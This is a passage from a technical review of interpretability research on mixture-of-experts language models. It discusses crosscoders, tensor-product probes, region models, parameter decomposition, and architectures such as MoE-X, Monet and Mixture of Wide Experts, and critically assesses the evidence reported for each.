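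The difference between selection and output explains only part of these scores. On gpt-oss-20b, the labels scored 0.383, not far below the 0.42 for explanations written from selected passages without SAE latents, so most of the gap comes from grouping the passages by latent. The scoring was also stricter than in the original study by Herbst and colleagues, where a rough match between label and passage was enough.

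Many of the experts that Zhuo and colleagues describe are mixed too. The labels at layer 30 include "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "programming string manipulation and recipes". At least a dozen of the 128 labels join themes with no obvious connection. There may be more such experts, because GPT-5.5 could use at most nine words per label and was told to drop the weaker themes if they didn't fit. It then assigned each expert to only one of eleven domains, so the expert for algorithms and fitness counts as "computing".

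The number of experts probably also matters. gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE have fewer experts per layer than Qwen3-30B-A3B, so each expert has to cover more subjects. *RouterInterp* argues that a layer handles far more narrow topics than it has experts, so every expert must take several. An expert's topics could be related, as in the Java expert, or unrelated, as in expert 72.

*RouterInterp* also suggests that experts may group tokens that need similar processing, even if their subjects differ. An expert could then have mixed inputs and coherent outputs. This may be true of expert 50, but expert 72 has two themes in its outputs as well. A test would compare input and output latents for the same experts in one layer of one model, with the same number of latents per expert and the same clustering method. Weighting the latents by the number of tokens on which they fire would keep rare ones from dominating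 the result.

An expert that handles a mix of topics can still represent each one separately. *RouterInterp* makes this point about the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues, where an expert may represent each of its features cleanly even if the router sends it an odd collection of them. Expert 72 seems to be an example in a real model, since the shared dictionary contains separate latents for two of its topics, algorithms and exercises.

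## Methods that align separate bases or let the basis vary

A crosscoder avoids the need to match latents between separate dictionaries. It has one list of latents for two or more activation spaces, but each latent has a separate output direction in every space. For spaces A and B, leaving out the offsets in the output,

f_j = ReLU(e_j^A·x^A + e_j^B·x^B + b_j)

x̂^A = Σ_j f_j d_j^A

x̂^B = Σ_j f_j d_j^B

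Here x^A and x^B are the activations that the same input produces in the two spaces. Training minimises

‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

This loss does not compare directions in A with directions in B. If a rotation Q is applied to all of B's activations, replacing e_j^B with Qe_j^B and d_j^B with Qd_j^B gives the same latents and loss. The two spaces can even have different numbers of dimensions. A crosscoder assumes that a concept is active on the same inputs in both spaces, with roughly proportional strength, instead of assuming a shared basis. It therefore needs paired data, with an activation from each space for every training example.

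The activation spaces a crosscoder reads can belong to two models or to several layers of one model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) also distinguishes crosscoders that reconstruct the layers they read from those that predict later layers from earlier ones. A crosscoder over layers can use a single latent for a concept whose direction changes across layers.

### Comparing a dense model with an MoE

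Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense model and an MoE from scratch. Each had five layers and the same number of active parameters. The training text was about a billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. They trained a crosscoder on the third-layer outputs of both models, and it explained about 87% of the variance.

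They sorted the latents by the lengths of their two output directions:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j^dense‖ − ‖d_j^MoE‖) / max(‖d_j^dense‖, ‖d_j^MoE‖))

A latent with Δ = 0 contributes only to the MoE's reconstruction, one with Δ = 1 only to the dense model's, and one with Δ = 0.5 equally to both.

| Label | Range of Δ | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0–0.3 | 910 | 3.9% |
| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 | 82.1% |
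| Dense-only | 0.7–1 | 3,226 | 14.0% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE learns fewer but more specialised features. However, their labels are loose. A latent counts as MoE-only if its dense direction is less than 60% as long as its MoE direction, so it may still contribute a lot to both models. The values of Δ did not form the three separate groups usually seen when researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version, so the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. Lengths also depend on how large each model's activations are, and the paper mentions no rescaling.

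The claim about specialisation has less support than the counts. Specialised latents would normally fire rarely, but the MoE-only latents fired more often than shared ones, and the dense-only latents fired less often. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what any of the latents respond to, leaving that to future work. The study also lacks a control crosscoder between two dense models with different random starting weights, which would show how many exclusive latents appear without any experts.

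### Near-zero cosines and tied directions

Chaudhari and colleagues obtained these counts with a non-standard crosscoder. They had first trained a standard one, but it classed many latents as shared even though their dense and MoE directions had cosine similarities near zero. They concluded that the standard method overestimates how much the models share.

We would expect correct matches to have near-zero cosines too, because the two models were trained from scratch and nothing in their training made them use the same direction for the same feature. Cosines are more informative between a model and its fine-tuned version, because both start with the same directions. A better test for false sharing would check whether a probe on either model's activations alone can predict which inputs make a latent fire, as it should if the latent is shared.

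To fix this, Chaudhari and colleagues designated some latents as shared in advance, tied their output directions so that d_j^dense = d_j^MoE, and gave them a smaller sparsity penalty than the others. Tying the directions imposes the shared-basis assumption that crosscoders were supposed to avoid. It also guarantees the cosines of about 1 that they report for these latents.

Suppose a feature has perpendicular directions u_A and u_B of length 1 in the two models. The best tied direction is the average, (u_A + u_B)/2, which captures only half of each direction's squared length. The remaining errors are t in one model and −t in the other, where

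t = (u_A − u_B)/2

A single untied latent with the output directions t and −t removes both errors. The crosscoder then represents one feature with two latents, one with a cosine of 1 and one with a cosine of −1, and Δ classifies both as shared. Chaudhari and colleagues found untied latents with cosines close to −1. Tying may have produced them, although using two active latents to represent one feature is inefficient. Checking whether these latents fire together with tied ones would help determine whether tying is the cause.

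In earlier comparisons with fine-tuned models, the penalty on shared latents was 0.1–0.2 times the penalty on the others. That ratio gave poor reconstructions here, and a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest this is because the two models were trained independently, which would also explain the near-zero cosines.

The crosscoder treats the MoE's layer output as one space, so the counts don't show whether its experts use the same direction for the same concept. The dense model could serve as a reference for checking this. If experts A and B represent French along different directions, the standard crosscoder may learn two French latents with nearly the same direction in the dense model but different directions in the MoE. Such pairs would be candidates for module-specific codes, though ordinary splitting of a concept by subject could also produce them.

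### A crosscoder over the experts of one model

A more direct approach is to treat each expert's output as a separate space. But a crosscoder needs paired activations, and most experts don't run on a given token. If 8 of 128 experts were chosen at random for each token, two particular experts would run together on 0.34% of tokens. Forcing all experts to run would supply the missing pairs, but each expert would then process many inputs unlike those it normally receives.

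The layer's common input x offers a way around this. A crosscoder could compute its latents from x and predict the output of each selected expert i:

f_j = ReLU(e_j·x + b_j)

Ê_i(x) = Σ_j f_j d_j^i + b^i

Training would count only the errors for selected experts, so experts A and B could both learn a direction for the French latent without ever running on the same token. This version assumes that x represents French in one way, or at least that a single latent can detect all the versions earlier layers produce.

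All experts write to the residual stream, so the cosine between d_j^A and d_j^B would be meaningful. A value near 1 would support the shared-basis assumption for that concept. A low value would be harder to interpret, because d_j^A is whatever expert A tends to add when x indicates French. Expert A might mark the language while B predicts accented letters. The intervention described earlier, which adds B's direction while only A is active, could distinguish these cases.

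In a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each latent would need 128 output directions with 2,048 coordinates each. A dictionary of 32,768 latents would therefore need 8.6 billion output weights, more than a quarter of the whole language model's parameter count. A first attempt would have to use a few experts or a much smaller dictionary.

Nobody seems to have published a crosscoder trained across the experts of a single model. The closest example is *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026), which trains a crosscoder on a personalised MoE and its original version. Each latent has one output direction for each version of the model, so all experts within a version still share a dictionary.

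### Probes that separate a role from a filler

Learning 128 unrelated directions for every concept would be wasteful if the experts' codes differ in a systematic way. Tensor-product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, are a way to describe such systematic differences. They store a structure as pairs of roles and fillers. In the sequence 2, 1, 7, the positions are the roles and the digits are the fillers. Adding up the vectors for the three digits would give the same result for 2, 7, 1. A tensor-product representation keeps the order by combining each filler vector f_i with its role vector r_i before adding:

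B = Σ_i r_i f_iᵀ

The matrix r_i f_iᵀ contains every product of an entry of r_i with an entry of f_i. If the role vectors are linearly independent, some vector q_j has dot product 1 with r_j and 0 with every other role vector. Then Bᵀq_j = f_j, which recovers the filler in role j.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, applied this idea to the Othello network. The 64 squares are the roles, and "mine", "yours" and "empty" are the fillers. Their probe maps an activation a linearly to a matrix B = M(a) and gives square s and label c the score

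score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The tensor-product probe learns the 64 square vectors, the three label vectors and M together. Its score is still linear in a, so each pair of a square and a label has an ordinary direction in activation space. The probe builds these 192 directions from shared parts instead of learning each one independently, as separate linear probes do.

With 52-dimensional square vectors and 2-dimensional label vectors, the tensor-product probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. A general low-rank approximation of the linear probes reached only 85% accuracy with the same number of parameters as the tensor-product probe, and needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%.

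The square vectors also contained information about the board's layout. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in this space were adjacent to it on the board, although the probe's training labels didn't include adjacency. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in the similarity between square vectors, but only 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors for the same boards, so the network contributes much of this structure. Changing a label in B and mapping the change back to the activations altered the predicted moves almost without error, even for several squares at once. But linear probes did about as well in this test, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself uses tensor products.

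### Using the module as the role

For a modular network, the role could be the module and the filler the concept. A probe on the output a of module m would use

score(m, c) = r_mᵀ M(a) f_c

The number of role dimensions determines how much the code can vary between modules. If every module has the same role vector, the method is a pooled probe. With one role dimension, it can represent opposite codes by giving modules the values 1 and −1. If each of M modules has its own role dimension and the fillers have enough dimensions, the probe can learn an unrelated direction for every module and concept, like a module-conditioned probe. A probe between these extremes assumes that the modules' codes differ in the same way for many concepts.

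A probe that combines a role vector for each expert with a filler vector for each concept could help with experts that rarely process a concept. For example, it could learn expert A's role vector from labelled data for other languages and the filler vector for French from other experts' data. It would then predict A's French direction without any French examples from A. Leaving some expert-concept pairs out of training would test whether this works. If the predictions fail even with many role dimensions, the experts' codes are probably not related in a simple way.

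A tensor-product probe could need far fewer weights than separate probes. For 58 concepts in 128 experts, with 2,048 coordinates each, separate probes have about 15.2 million weights, while a tensor-product probe with 8 role dimensions and 16 filler dimensions would have about 264,000. However, it needs labelled concepts and a record of which expert produced each output, and a researcher has to guess the structure in advance. The experts in a layer may have no geometry to guide that guess, unlike the squares on a board.

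Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested tensor-product representations on the MoE model gpt-oss-20b and several other language models. The roles were subject, verb and object in sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". They trained a separate model to build the activation at the full stop from each role and its filler (the word in that role), and it captured more than 60% of the variance in each language model. Linear probes calculated from the separate model's weights largely matched trained probes.

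This shows that one set of word vectors can serve several grammatical roles in an MoE's activations. It is weak evidence about the experts, because every activation came from a full stop in the same sentence pattern, so routing may have varied little. Neither study used modules as roles. Zhang and McCoy also report that their approach extended to role-filler pairs left out of training, as an expert-based version would need to.

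### Regions with their own directions

Another approach is to infer the context from the activation itself. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the residual stream into regions and gave each one a few directions of its own. They used a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model in which an activation from region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

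Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its local directions, z says how far x lies along them, and ε is noise. The noise is independent between coordinates and has the same covariance Ψ in every region. The probability that x belongs to region k is

R_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_i π_i N(x; μ_i, C_i), with C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

where N is the normal density and π_k is the overall share of activations in region k. Rotating the columns of W_k among themselves changes nothing in this model, so only the subspace they span has a definite meaning.

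To train their model, Shafran and colleagues first ran the k-means algorithm on four million activations to find centres close to the data. Starting from these centres and random local directions, they adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make 100 million activations as probable as possible under the model. They trained models on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region. Each region therefore needs 11 vectors (its centre and ten directions), while an SAE latent needs two (an encoder and a decoder vector).

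Some regions were narrow. One covered the word "National", and its local directions separated the word's use in sports leagues from its use in government bodies. Other regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions the researchers checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

In one test, the researchers edited activations to try to change a single variable in the model's computation, such as a place's continent. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma-2-2B. The DAS method uses labelled data to find the directions to edit.

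| Variable | SAE | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |

Using only the centres gave almost the same results for continent, language and country, but cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from about 80% to 39%. An activation's region can thus encode one concept while its position within that region encodes another, and a search for a single global direction could miss both.

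Shafran and colleagues also found that, weighted by size, interpretable parts made up 96% of a reconstruction from regions and 29% of one from SAE latents. This comparison is less convincing because people judged whether an activation's position within its region was meaningful, while a language model compared SAE latents with existing written descriptions. Steering the models towards region centres usually worked better than steering with SAE latents, but prompting and a supervised method worked better still.

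This method assumes that nearby activations use the same local directions, instead of assuming one basis for all activations. It could separate experts' codes if the experts' outputs fall in different regions. For example, if two modules represent French with opposite signs but have different average outputs, each can have its own region and its own sign for French. Like a nonlinear probe, the method fails if nothing else in the activation indicates which module produced it.

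The method doesn't match directions between regions, so a researcher would still have to find which directions in each region represent French. It also groups activations by similarity, which may reflect the topic or the word rather than the expert. Both models in the study are dense. In an MoE, a researcher could compare the regions of the layer's input with the router's choices. The two may partly agree, because the router without trainable weights described earlier assigns tokens to experts by their similarity to an average, much as k-means assigns points to centres. For the experts' outputs, the router's record could replace the inferred region, although ten directions may be far too few for an expert with hundreds of neurons.

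### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights into pieces. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for pieces that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with few of them needed for any one input. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so the method used a lot of memory. It also worked only for a narrow range of settings.

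Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

A piece reads the activation along V_c and writes along U_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition. A small trained function estimates how important piece c is on input x, as a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

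m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g_c = 1 always stays intact, while one with g_c = 0 can shrink by any amount. The network has to give the same output as before despite these changes, and a penalty on g_c pushes it to rely on as few pieces as possible. In toy networks, this recovered the known mechanisms.

The weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, described earlier, selected individual weights for an entire subtask. Parameter decomposition can select pieces that each span many weights, and it can select a different set of pieces for each token. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs the gradients for single examples rather than reconstructing the weights.

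Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer dense language model with 67 million parameters. They used both random multipliers and ones selected by an optimiser to cause as much damage as possible. The final decomposition used 9,972 pieces, and a token needed about 205 of them on average. Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they defined importance. The original model had reached that loss after roughly a tenth of its training.

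The decomposition was not robust to determined attacks. After 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, the KL divergence between the new and original outputs was 0.83 (0 means identical), and after 320 steps it was 40. Some pieces judged unimportant therefore still matter in particular combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, because an optimiser can exploit small amounts of interference that have almost no effect in normal use. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more scalable form of parameter decomposition, grounded in activation space.

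### Weight pieces in an MoE

Parameter decomposition assumes that each input needs only a few simple pieces of the weights. It doesn't require a direction to mean the same thing in different modules, because every piece has its own reading and writing directions. Its developers say it can be applied to any architecture, but no one seems to have published an application to an MoE.

The closest evidence comes from attention heads, which are small modules that run in parallel. In the dense language model, the pieces of the attention matrices usually spanned several heads, and Bushnaq and colleagues could often interpret what these pieces did. The boundaries between heads therefore did not match the boundaries between functions. But all heads run on every token, so the result may not carry over to experts.

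To let a piece span several experts, a researcher could join their output matrices side by side:

y = [W_down^1 ... W_down^128] (g_1 h_1, ..., g_128 h_128)

For a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the joined matrix has 2,048 rows and 98,304 columns. A single rank-one piece could combine French-related activity from neurons in many experts and write it along one direction. If the experts used perpendicular directions, representing French would take several pieces.

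The number of pieces would still be a poor test of the shared-basis assumption. The 2026 method adds a penalty that favours splitting pieces that are important on many inputs, so it could split French by expert even if all experts wrote it in the same direction. Comparing the writing directions U_c would solve this problem, because they all lie in the residual stream. Finding the pieces to compare is harder, because the method groups pieces that are important at the same token, and two experts that handle French may rarely run on the same token.

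Routing also complicates the decomposition, because shrinking a piece in one layer slightly changes the input to later routers, which may then select different experts and make the output jump. A researcher could keep the original selections during training, but the decomposition would then leave out how the model chooses its experts. A single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B also has about 604 million expert weights, nine times the total parameter count of the 67-million-parameter model. The toy MoE described earlier would be a more practical first test, since its features and each expert's directions for them are already known.

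## Architectures designed to make their modules readable

Sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and parameter decomposition all start from a trained network and search it for units that people can interpret. The alternative is to build the network so that its own units are readable without a learned dictionary. Four recent designs do this with experts or similar modules.

### One long list of neurons

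An MoE layer is mathematically identical to a single wide layer in which most neurons are zero. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from this fact. Let h_i be the neuron activations of expert i and W_i its output matrix. The gate weight g_i is a single number, so it can move inside the product:

y = Σ_i g_i (W_i h_i) = Σ_i W_i (g_i h_i)

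As in the joined matrix suggested for parameter decomposition, put the output matrices of all M experts side by side and stack their weighted activations:

W = [W_1 W_2 ... W_M]

z = (g_1 h_1, g_2 h_2, ..., g_M h_M)

y = W z

The blocks of z that belong to unselected experts are zero.

The list z gives all the experts' neurons a common coordinate system. Neuron 5 of expert A and neuron 5 of expert B are now different entries, so pooling activations no longer mixes up unrelated neurons that happen to have the same number. A pooled linear probe with weights v reads

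v·z = Σ_i g_i (v_i·h_i)

where v_i is the block of v that belongs to expert i. The probe therefore has separate weights for every expert, much like a module-conditioned probe, though all experts share one offset.

This solves the numbering problem for any MoE, but it doesn't change what the experts compute. If expert A detects French with its neuron 5 and expert B with its neuron 300, z has two entries for French, and the algebra neither links them nor makes their columns in W point the same way.

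### MoE-X: few active neurons in each expert

Yang and colleagues argue that a layer is easier to interpret if it is wide and few of its neurons are active. Width gives each feature room for its own neuron, and sparse activity reduces interference. An ordinary MoE is wide, but nearly all the neurons in its selected experts are active.

Their design, MoE-X, makes two changes. The experts use ReLU, and the router favours experts that will have few active neurons. Counting those neurons exactly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number. For each input coordinate c, let μ_ic and σ_ic² be the mean and variance of the weights with which expert i's neurons read x_c. If these weights were independent draws from normal distributions, a neuron's value before ReLU would have mean and variance

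m_i = Σ_c μ_ic x_c

s_i² = Σ_c σ_ic² x_c²

and an expert with D neurons would have about D·Φ(m_i/s_i) active ones. The router selects the experts with the lowest m_i/s_i. It has no weight matrix of its own, so training an expert's input weights also changes which tokens the expert receives.

With two of eight experts active, the average number of active neurons fell from about 4,091 with the usual GELU activation to 313 with ReLU, and adding the new router reduced it to 166. The training objective is next-token prediction plus a small load-balancing loss.

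Yang and colleagues first tested MoE-X on chess, training eight-layer models to predict the next character in records of games. The moves determine the board, so the researchers could compare each neuron with 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Their coverage score is the best F1 that any single neuron achieves for each fact, averaged over the facts. For the reconstruction score, they collected all neurons at least 95% precise for a fact, predicted the fact whenever any of these fired, and computed the F1 of the resulting board. The models in the table have the same number of active parameters.

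| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 type) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better-scoring variant | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X has almost the same coverage as a standard MoE but much better reconstruction. Most of that gain comes from ReLU, which raised reconstruction to 0.829 on its own, while the new router alone raised it only to 0.740. MoE models also have more neurons from which to pick the best. In a preliminary study, a dense layer with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, so width alone may explain much of the MoE models' coverage if the two experiments are comparable.

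The experts' initial weights matter even more. In MoE-X, the experts began as copies of a trained dense layer. When MoE-X was trained from scratch instead, it scored 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction, slightly below the reconstruction score of a dense model with extra training (0.674). Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training, since each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens.

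Duplicate features could be another reason. After copying, every feature starts out in the same position in all eight experts, with the same output direction. If these copies still detect the same piece on the same square, but each only on the inputs that the router sends to it, then each copy is precise but misses most cases. The reconstruction score combines the copies, while coverage judges them one at a time, so copying would help reconstruction more. The results are consistent with this, since reconstruction rose by 0.183 and coverage by 0.030. Comparing the output columns of neurons in matching positions would show whether the experts still share directions.

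The researchers trained MoE-X models with 180 million and 555 million active parameters on ordinary text. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 random neurons and then judged which new passages would activate them. The smaller MoE-X did about as well as an SAE on GPT-2 Small. The larger one did better, but it was also larger than GPT-2 Small.

On one standard test, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, worse than the 18.36 of a standard MoE of the same size. The larger MoE-X scored 14.78, better than the standard MoE's 15.43. Replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised its perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60, an increase that MoE-X avoids.

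### Monet: a quarter of a million experts per layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, make the expert itself the readable unit. Their layers have 262,144 experts each, in the hope that every expert handles a single concept. Storing so many networks separately would take too much memory. One version of Monet therefore stores 512 input parts and 512 output parts, and treats each of the 512² combinations as an expert:

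E_ij(x) = V_j φ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

where φ is the activation function. The gate weight of the combination is a product, p_i q_j. For a single set of routing scores, and leaving out the offsets c_j, the layer's output is

y = Σ_j q_j V_j [ Σ_i p_i φ(U_i x + b_i) ]

The sum in brackets adds the neurons of all selected input parts position by position before they reach any output part. Neuron 5, for example, therefore has the same output direction whichever input part produced it. This version of Monet imposes a shared basis on its experts' neurons, whereas MoE-X keeps each expert's neurons separate. A second version of Monet splits experts into left and right halves, and half of its matrix products have the same property.

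The training objective adds two terms to the language-modelling loss:

L = L_LM + λ L_unif + λ L_amb

L_unif pushes the model toward using all parts equally. L_amb is the average of 1 minus the largest gate weight, so minimizing it pushes the router toward a single choice per token.

Park and colleagues trained models with up to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, the left-right version averaged 0.511 over eight benchmarks, compared with 0.520 for a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters. The gap was similar at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, the gap widened to 0.017 when the prompt included five worked examples.

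Researchers read an expert by looking at the tokens on which its gate weight is highest. One expert responds to the names of U.S. states and another to the "Bay" in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues contrast the "Bayesian" expert with one for "Bay" as a place, but seven of the ten tokens they list for it are "Water", in names like "South Florida Water Management District".

Removing experts gives stronger evidence. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. They then removed all of a subject's experts and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Averaged over their 14 subjects, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on the targeted subject and by about 0.2 on the others. The targeted drop ranged from 5.5 points for chemistry to 0.4 for the miscellaneous category. These drops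 are small, but models of this size answered only about 35% of the questions correctly, and guessing gives 25%.

The effect was clearer for programming languages. Removing one language's experts lowered the success rate in that language by 9 to 31 points and in the others by 0.6 to 1.8 on average. In a third test, Park and colleagues removed the 4.1% of experts whose routing correlated most with toxic text. The probability of toxic output after toxic prompts fell from 0.93 to 0.77, and the average benchmark score did not change.

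All these tests remove many experts at once. On average, 2.2% of the experts in each layer, or nearly 5,800, belonged to each subject, which suggests that a subject occupies many places in the layer. The results support the claim that related knowledge sits in experts that can be removed together, but they provide little evidence about whether any single expert has only one meaning.

In the chess test, Monet scored below the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the product p_i q_j prevents experts from being selected independently. However, the test may have examined the wrong unit, since they say that for MoE models they examined neuron activations scaled by gate weights, whereas Monet's designers read the gate weights themselves.

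### Mixture of Decoders: one base matrix, many rescalings

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replace a feed-forward layer in a finished dense model. Their Mixture of Decoders is therefore closer to a transcoder than the other three designs are. It keeps a dense hidden vector h and applies a few of N linear maps to it:

ŷ = Σ_n a_n W_n h

Only K of the coefficients a_n are non-zero. Tens of thousands of full matrices would be far too large, so each one is a rescaled version of a common matrix W_0:

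W_n = diag(c_n) W_0

ŷ = (Σ_n a_n c_n) ⊙ (W_0 h)

All the maps read the same neurons, so there is no numbering problem. If neuron j writes along d_j in the base matrix, it writes along c_n ⊙ d_j in map n. The maps can encode a concept differently, but only by stretching, shrinking or flipping individual output coordinates.

A transcoder with K active latents can only combine K fixed directions on a given token, so it tends to approximate the layer poorly when K is small. The Mixture of Decoders doesn't have this limit, because W_n has the same rank as W_0 if c_n has no zeros.

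Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the original layer's output, divided by the length of that output. Oldfield and colleagues compared replacement layers in four models, the largest being Llama-3.2-3B. The Mixture of Decoders preserved the language model's loss better than transcoders at every sparsity level they tested, and its reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller. For GPT-2 Small, the new layer has 37.7 million weights, about eight times as many as the layer it replaces.

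The researchers also checked whether single units predict known properties of text, such as the category of a news article. The best maps did about as well as the best transcoder latents.

A map is a more complicated unit than a latent, though. Its coefficient a_n may show that it responds to sports news, but its contribution W_n h depends on the whole dense hidden vector and can point in a different direction on every input. It is therefore easier to tell when a map is active than what it does.

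### Mixture of Wide Experts: one output coordinate each

The newest of the four designs moves the readable unit to the layer's output. In the language models of Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, each layer has 768 experts and a 768-dimensional output. Every expert reads the whole input and has eight neurons, but writes to only one output coordinate:

y_e = g_e u_e(x) if the router selects expert e, and y_e = 0 otherwise

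The router selects 38 experts per token. The model trains on next-token prediction with two small routing losses, so no part of the objective directly rewards readability.

This design forces each module to use its own code. If two experts in a layer both encode French, they must use different coordinates, so their directions are perpendicular. A pooled probe can still add up the French coordinates, and it picks up less noise than in the earlier calculations because the coordinates of unselected experts are exactly zero. This holds only for the output of one layer, because attention and the other layers write to the same coordinates in the residual stream.

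Mankash and colleagues trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. To measure readability, a language model described a coordinate from passages where it was highly active and then rated how well the description fitted new ones. If r is this rating and q is the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate, then

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

A vague description that fits everything therefore scores zero. The last column gives the specificity of SAE latents trained on the same outputs.

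| Model | Evaluation loss | Own coordinates | Randomly rotated coordinates | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Standard MoE | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 | – |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 |

The Mixture of Wide Experts is the only model in the comparison whose own coordinates are more readable than random directions, and they are about as readable as the dense model's SAE latents. Because the design has both exclusive coordinates and sparse outputs, the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Testing an ordinary layer that kept only its 38 largest output values would help to separate them.

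The standard MoE had the least readable output coordinates, even though single neurons inside ordinary experts often seem close to monosemantic. It also had by far the lowest loss. The Mixture of Wide Experts performed slightly better than the dense model with the same amount of computation, but its perplexity was about 22% higher than the standard MoE's. Some of that gap may be because the standard MoE had 33% more parameters and used 3% more computation.

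In a smaller experiment, one of 32 known causes produced two noisy patterns of bits in each example, and the model had to predict one pattern from the other without being shown the cause. All three architectures were equally accurate, and the routers of both MoE designs separated the causes about equally well. But the standard MoE mixed the causes again in its output, while the coordinates in the Mixture of Wide Experts each responded to fewer causes. Removing one expert's coordinates also harmed predictions for a narrower set of causes.

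### How the evidence compares

The four designs can't be ranked by their explanation scores, because the studies used different judges, texts and units. The scores also measure only whether a description predicts when a unit is active. The tests based on chess positions and hidden causes have answers that don't depend on a judge, but they cover simple concepts in small models. Of all these evaluations, only the chess test compares two of the designs directly, and the designers of one of those two ran it.

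| Design | Readable unit | Largest model tested | Main intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Gate weight of an expert | 4.1 billion parameters | Removing groups of experts |
| MoE-X | Neuron in an expert | 555 million active parameters | None |
| Mixture of Decoders | Coefficient of a linear map | Layers of a 3-billion-parameter model | Amplifying one map |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | Output coordinate | 274 million parameters | Removing and adding coordinates |

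The largest model in these studies has less than a seventh of the parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Larger trials may exist, but none of the four papers reports one. Scale could change the results. In a 10-layer pilot, the Mixture of Wide Experts had a higher loss than the dense model, and it reached a lower loss only with more layers and more training.

### Are the readable units the ones the model uses?

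A clear description of a unit, like an accurate probe, doesn't show that the model uses the unit as described. Later layers can read along any direction in the residual stream, so they may use combinations of coordinates that no single label describes.

Yang and colleagues reply that MoE-X is inherently faithful because its neurons are the model's own, whereas an SAE's reconstruction leaves something out. Reading the neurons directly does avoid that loss, but the descriptions given to them can still be wrong. GPT-2's neurons are also the model's own, and their labels are often misleading.

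Oldfield and colleagues raise the objection themselves and answer it with a steering experiment. They amplified single maps in the model and asked two language models whether the generated texts shared a theme. The maps did about as well as transcoder latents. However, the experiment used a multiplier of 100, so it shows a map's effect under strong amplification, which may differ from its effect in normal use.

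Mankash and colleagues also say that a coherent description doesn't guarantee a causal role. In one of their tests, the model completed "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". They then set to zero four active coordinates with labels about numbers and measurements. The score for "degrees" fell by 1.79, compared with at most 0.15 for 95% of randomly chosen sets of coordinates from the same layers.

The score for "degrees" dropped by 1.79, but its probability fell only from 0.715 to 0.670. If no other score had changed, the probability would have fallen to about 0.30, so the scores of competing words must have dropped almost as much. The four coordinates affect the model's output, but they do little to favour "degrees" over the alternatives.

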